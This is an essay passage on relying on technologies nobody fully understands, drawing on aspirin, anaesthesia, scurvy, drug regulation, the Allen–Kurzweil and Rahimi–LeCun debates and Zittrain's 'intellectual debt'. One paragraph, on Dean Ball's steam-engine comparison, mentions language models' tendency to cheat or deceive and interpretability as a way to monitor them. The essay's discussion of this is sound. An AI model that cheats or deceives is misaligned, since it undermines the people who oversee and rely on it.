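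Because no one knew how aspirin worked, doctors missed one of its uses. Around 1950 Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils out bled a lot. He guessed that aspirin might prevent the clots that cause heart attacks, gave it to thousands of men, and reported good results in minor journals. He had no comparison group, and few doctors took notice. After 1971, researchers worked out why he might have been right. Aspirin disables an enzyme that platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, need to make a clotting chemical. Platelets have no nucleus, so they cannot replace the enzyme, and a small dose works for a platelet's whole life of about ten days. In 1988 a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks found that a month of low-dose aspirin cut deaths from heart and circulatory causes by 23 per cent.

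The explanation also led to a harmful drug. In the early 1990s, researchers found a second form of the enzyme, which seemed to cause much of the swelling while the first form protected the stomach. Companies designed drugs to block only the second. One of them, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), was easier on the stomach but increased the risk of heart attacks, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after five years on the market. Researchers had good reason to develop the drug based on the mechanism, but they could only discover its other effects through trials.

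### Anaesthesia

On 16 October 1846, at Massachusetts General Hospital, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient while a surgeon operated on the patient's neck. The news reached London within weeks. Practitioners soon learned which vapours worked, how much to give and what an overdose looked like.

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that anaesthetics that dissolve better in oil are stronger. The lowest concentration that keeps half of patients still when a surgeon cuts them, multiplied by the drug's solubility in oil, is similar even for drugs of very different strengths. For isoflurane, a modern anaesthetic, the concentration is 1.15 per cent and the solubility is 91, which gives about 1.0. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, needs a concentration ninety times higher, 104 per cent, but its solubility is only 1.4, which gives about 1.5. (A concentration above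 100 per cent means that nitrous oxide is not enough by itself at normal pressure.)

Most researchers now think that anaesthetics act on proteins, including channels through which neurons inhibit one another. For most of the twentieth century, people believed that the drugs worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of neurons, a theory that predicted the strength of new drugs well. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also interfere with a firefly protein when no fat is present, with much the same pattern of strengths. Mice with a single change in one of these inhibitory channels still pull away from a pinch after a dose of propofol that would keep normal mice still. How effects on these channels add up to a loss of consciousness is still only partly explained.

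Patients also died because doctors did not understand chloroform's effects. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, aged fifteen, died within minutes of breathing chloroform for the removal of a toenail. Doctors argued for sixty years over whether chloroform stopped the breathing or the heart. In 1889 a commission in Hyderabad experimented on hundreds of animals and concluded that breathing always failed first, so doctors needed to watch only the breathing. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed that even light chloroform anaesthesia could cause a fatal, chaotic heart rhythm in cats.

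A later discovery shows that even a partial explanation can improve treatment. Some families carry a fault in a channel that controls calcium in muscle, and certain anaesthetics make their muscles overheat and break down. Most patients who had this reaction used to die. From the late 1970s doctors could give dantrolene, which reduces the release of calcium, and most now survive. But theory has contributed little to the general improvement in safety. In a large American survey around 1950, anaesthesia contributed to about one death in every 1,500 operations. Estimates for rich countries are now nearer one in 100,000. Doctors mostly credit better training, better equipment, and monitors that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath.

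### Lemons and limes

Scurvy makes gums bleed and old wounds open, and it killed many sailors on long voyages. In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, kept twelve sick sailors on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different remedy. The remedies were cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater, a medicinal paste, and two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then, one of the men eating it was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest.

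James Lind did not know what in citrus fruit cured scurvy. He thought the disease came largely from damp air blocking perspiration, and he recommended preserving the juice by concentrating it over heat, which destroys most of the vitamin C. The Royal Navy did not generally supply its ships with lemon juice until 1795, after which scurvy nearly disappeared from the fleet.

The navy then partly lost the cure for scurvy when it switched in the 1860s from Mediterranean lemons to limes from the British West Indies. Lime juice is roughly a quarter as effective, though it would have worked just as well if acid were what prevented scurvy. The way suppliers stored and processed the juice weakened it further. Nobody noticed at first, because steamships had made voyages so short that sailors seldom needed it. But the British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 did need it, and scurvy broke out. Many doctors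 then concluded that citrus had never been the cure and blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. That theory was still influential when Robert Scott's men got scurvy in Antarctica in 1902.

In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, in Norway, gave guinea pigs scurvy by feeding them only grain. Their choice of animal was lucky, because most laboratory animals make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now test any food in weeks instead of waiting for evidence from a polar expedition, and in 1918 Harriette Chick's group in London used the method to measure how lemons and limes differed in protecting against scurvy. Chemists had identified the vitamin by 1932 and could synthesize it a year later.

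The navy used an effective cure for 65 years without needing a theory of how it worked, but it needed a theory, or at least a new trial, when it changed the recipe.

### What regulators ask for instead

Some drugs are still used without a known mechanism. Zittrain reports that, according to the official information for modafinil, the mechanism by which it keeps people awake "is unknown". According to Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, 7 per cent of approved drugs reportedly have no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug mainly acts), and up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. A later count, in *Comparison of FDA Approved Kinase Targets to Clinical Trial Ones*, matched 1,521 of 1,767 drugs approved in the United States to a primary target, leaving 246, or about 14 per cent, without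 a match.

These figures measure slightly different things. Some drugs, such as antacids that neutralise stomach acid, have no target because they don't need one. Researchers know a target for propofol but still cannot fully explain how it causes unconsciousness. Because knowing a drug's target is not enough to explain its mechanism, the share of drugs that nobody can explain from start to finish is probably higher than 18 per cent.

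The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a drug's mechanism to be known. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* explains that a drug can be approved if it is shown to be safe and to have some efficacy, and gives the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug whose mechanism is still unclear. If the mechanism is well understood, the developer may be able to shorten or skip the middle phase of testing. The eCFR's labeling rules for older drugs require the label to state that the mode of action is unknown when that is the case.

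The law requires evidence from controlled trials instead of an explanation. In these trials, some patients get the drug and comparable patients do not. Companies must also keep reporting harm after the drug is on sale. Craven's thousands of patients would not have satisfied the FDA, because he had nobody to compare them with.

For some very rare genetic conditions, a trial of that kind is impossible because there are too few patients. FDA's draft *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, published in February 2026, covers treatments designed for individuals whose condition has a known biological cause. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*, a law firm's summary, stresses that this is not a new route to approval. Developers may combine evidence about the mechanism with small, focused trials where randomised trials are unworkable.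 The agency therefore wants to know more about how a treatment works when developers can test it less, a standard that would also suit language models.

### Allen, Kurzweil and the brain

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from ignorance, that nobody can build what nobody understands. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and paid for a large brain research institute, argued along these lines in *Technology Review* in October 2011. His target was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by about 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument, which in short is:

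1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers.
2. Such software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely to succeed by 2045.
4. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen based much of his argument on what he called the complexity brake, the idea that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. This idea alone doesn't rule out building a mind without understanding a brain. But *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes a stricter claim, that creating the software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

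Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had exaggerated the brain's complexity. The genome contains the design of the brain, which Kurzweil estimated at only tens of millions of bytes, yet an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. He said the difference comes from repeating similar patterns an enormous number of times, and from learning, which AI systems can do too.

This argument is good about building but weak about understanding, because a genome, like the code that defines a neural network, may be a short recipe for something that has no short explanation. The recipe is enough for an engineer who only wants to produce the thing.

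Kurzweil noted in his reply that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". This has remained true. By training models on text, engineers got them to write new mathematical proofs at a time when neuroscientists could not predict which neurons in a worm would respond to which others. Breeders similarly changed dogs and cattle for thousands of years without genetics, by selecting animals for the results they wanted.

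Allen could still answer, perhaps rightly, that these models fall short of human-level AI and that 2045 is a long way off. His forecast would then depend on how fast AI research is moving, and our ignorance of the brain would do little to support it. AI Impacts considered the pace of research an open question on the evidence Allen gave.

In another reply to Allen that month, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Lincoln Cannon argued that scanning would let people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen's argument is stronger on this point. He had pointed out that even a good scan is not enough to build a working model unless you know how the parts behave, and the worm's wiring diagram has turned out to have this problem. People can train a network without understanding brains, but they need to understand at least a brain's cells to copy it.

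### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017, AI researchers argued publicly about whether they need theory if they can build systems without understanding them. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won a test-of-time award for an earlier paper, and Rahimi used the acceptance speech to attack his own field. Synced (2017) reported his most famous sentence, "Machine learning has become alchemy," by which he meant that researchers were relying on tricks that worked without anyone knowing why. He also wished that the conference's old "rigor police" would come back, according to a forum thread, *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017).

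Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory of them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He thought that theorists like simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He wrote that blaming engineers for this was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

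LeCun's best evidence came from his own field. Although neural networks worked well, researchers had abandoned them for more than ten years in favor of methods with proofs, because nobody could prove that training a network would reach a good solution. LeCun compared these researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp, knowing he dropped them somewhere else.

His list of inventions is less convincing because, for each one, he names a theory that came later and leaves out the theories that came before. James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The Wright brothers had no full theory of lift, but they tested about two hundred wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Newcomen's engine used air pressure,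 which people already understood quite well. These cases support the narrower claim that engineers can often make a lot of progress with a partial theory and many careful measurements.

Rahimi could accept that, and *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) suggests that LeCun was partly answering points Rahimi had not made. According to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues gave a talk and paper the following year asking for things any engineer could do: removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and running basic sanity checks on its results. Smeaton did much the same with his model engine fifty years before Carnot.

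How much a record of success proves depends on what the technology has to do. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the early history of cryptography to alchemy too. For about three centuries, many people thought the Vigenère cipher was unbreakable only because they could not break it, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for doing so in 1863. Pumping water with an engine shows that it works, but a cipher has to resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so a long record of success is much weaker evidence that it is secure. Claims that a model will never help an attacker are closer to claims that a cipher is secure than to claims that an engine works.

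In October 2026 Dean Ball compared language models to steam engines in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He accepts that nobody truly understands how the models work, but observes that this has a precedent, since for a long time people knew only that steam engines worked. Scientific inquiry then led to thermodynamics, and he sees interpretability as one similar pursuit for neural networks. If it succeeded, he writes, developers might be able to reduce a model's tendency to cheat or deceive, and monitor its internal activity while people use it.

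Ball says that this is far off. Carnot's theory came 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and the comparison doesn't guarantee that a theory will come at all. Interpretability also may not be the part of AI research that resembles thermodynamics. Carnot's result applies to every heat engine without describing any engine's parts, so it is more like the general theory of training that some researchers hope for. Ball wants developers to be able to find the faulty part in a particular machine and adjust it, which is closer to a boiler inspector's work.

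### Where the comparison is weak

A Newcomen engine pumped water, and aspirin has a short list of uses, each of which can be tested. No trial could cover everything people do with a general AI model. They use it to write software, draft contracts and get advice on their marriages, and it often has access to the internet and to other programs.

Aspirin is the same molecule that Bayer sold in 1899, so every year of use adds to the evidence about it. AI models are replaced too quickly to build up evidence in this way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned to release its successor in October, whereas the trial of aspirin in heart attacks took nearly three years to enrol its patients. Each new model needs testing again even when everything suggests that it is at least as good as the last, just as limes did when the navy switched to them from lemons.

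Failures also differ in how far they spread. A boiler explosion kills people nearby, and inspectors can learn from the wreckage before the next one, whereas a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy at once. This is only a difference of degree, because drugs can also fail widely. In the late 1950s, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it had harmed about 10,000 babies before companies withdrew it.

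In a few respects AI developers are better off than Newcomen or Lind. They can run a million tests in a day without making anyone ill, record everything a model does, and correct every copy on their own servers in an afternoon. Lind's trial had twelve sailors and enough fruit for six days. These advantages help only if developers use them, and they help little with weights that people have already downloaded.

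### Intellectual debt

Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people use answers they can't explain. He first published the idea in July 2019, adapting it from technical debt, the engineers' term for the problems that quick fixes cause later. In 2012, for example, a routine change to the Royal Bank of Scotland's old and tangled software left millions of customers unable to use their money for days.

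He does not object to such borrowing in general. Only a pedant, he writes, would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he gives three reasons to worry as machine learning extends the practice from drugs to almost everything:

- Without a theory, it is hard to predict how a system will deal with unusual inputs. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image recogniser became certain that it showed guacamole.
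- Unexplained systems will feed their answers to one another, with results that nobody planned.
- Companies own much of the data and may be satisfied with answers alone, while public funding follows the same fashion, so fewer people will be looking for the theories.

The worry about interaction is the most original. The 1,767 approved drugs counted above form about 1.56 million pairs, and some patients take three or more drugs. Nobody can run a trial for each pair, so doctors discover many interactions when patients fall ill.

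Zittrain's best example involves no machine learning at all. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest copy of an ordinary used book about flies was on sale at Amazon for over $1.7 million. He watched the prices for some days and worked out the rules behind them. One seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.27059 times the first one's price, presumably because he did not own the book and would have to buy it from his rival if anybody ordered it. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by

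0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At one round a day, the price doubles about every three days. A book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million in 44 days.

Both rules are easy to understand. The absurd price came from their combination, which neither seller was watching. This supports Zittrain's fear that a world full of interacting models will be hard to predict, but it also means that even a complete explanation of each model on its own would not remove the danger.

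Zittrain wants society to keep a balance sheet of its intellectual debt, a record of where it relies on answers that nobody can explain. He also suggests that owners of widely used algorithms and data should have to deposit copies where academics can study them. He worries much less about a model that invents pizza toppings than about one that gives medical advice.

Zittrain cites a reply from the philosopher David Weinberger that some relationships in nature may be predictable with enough computing power and yet have no simple theory behind them. If so, the debt metaphor is misleading, because nobody could ever have found such a theory, and refusing the prediction would gain us nothing. Zittrain finds this fascinating but answers that AI will add to such cases, because people will build systems that only other AI can predict.

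Anaesthesia suggests that a technology can be made safer without being explained. After 180 years, doctors still can't fully explain how anaesthetics work, but their patients are far safer than they were, mainly because somebody monitors each one throughout and knows what to do when a reading changes. The sellers of the fly book could also have protected themselves without a theory of how pricing programs interact, by requiring a person to approve any price over a thousand dollars.
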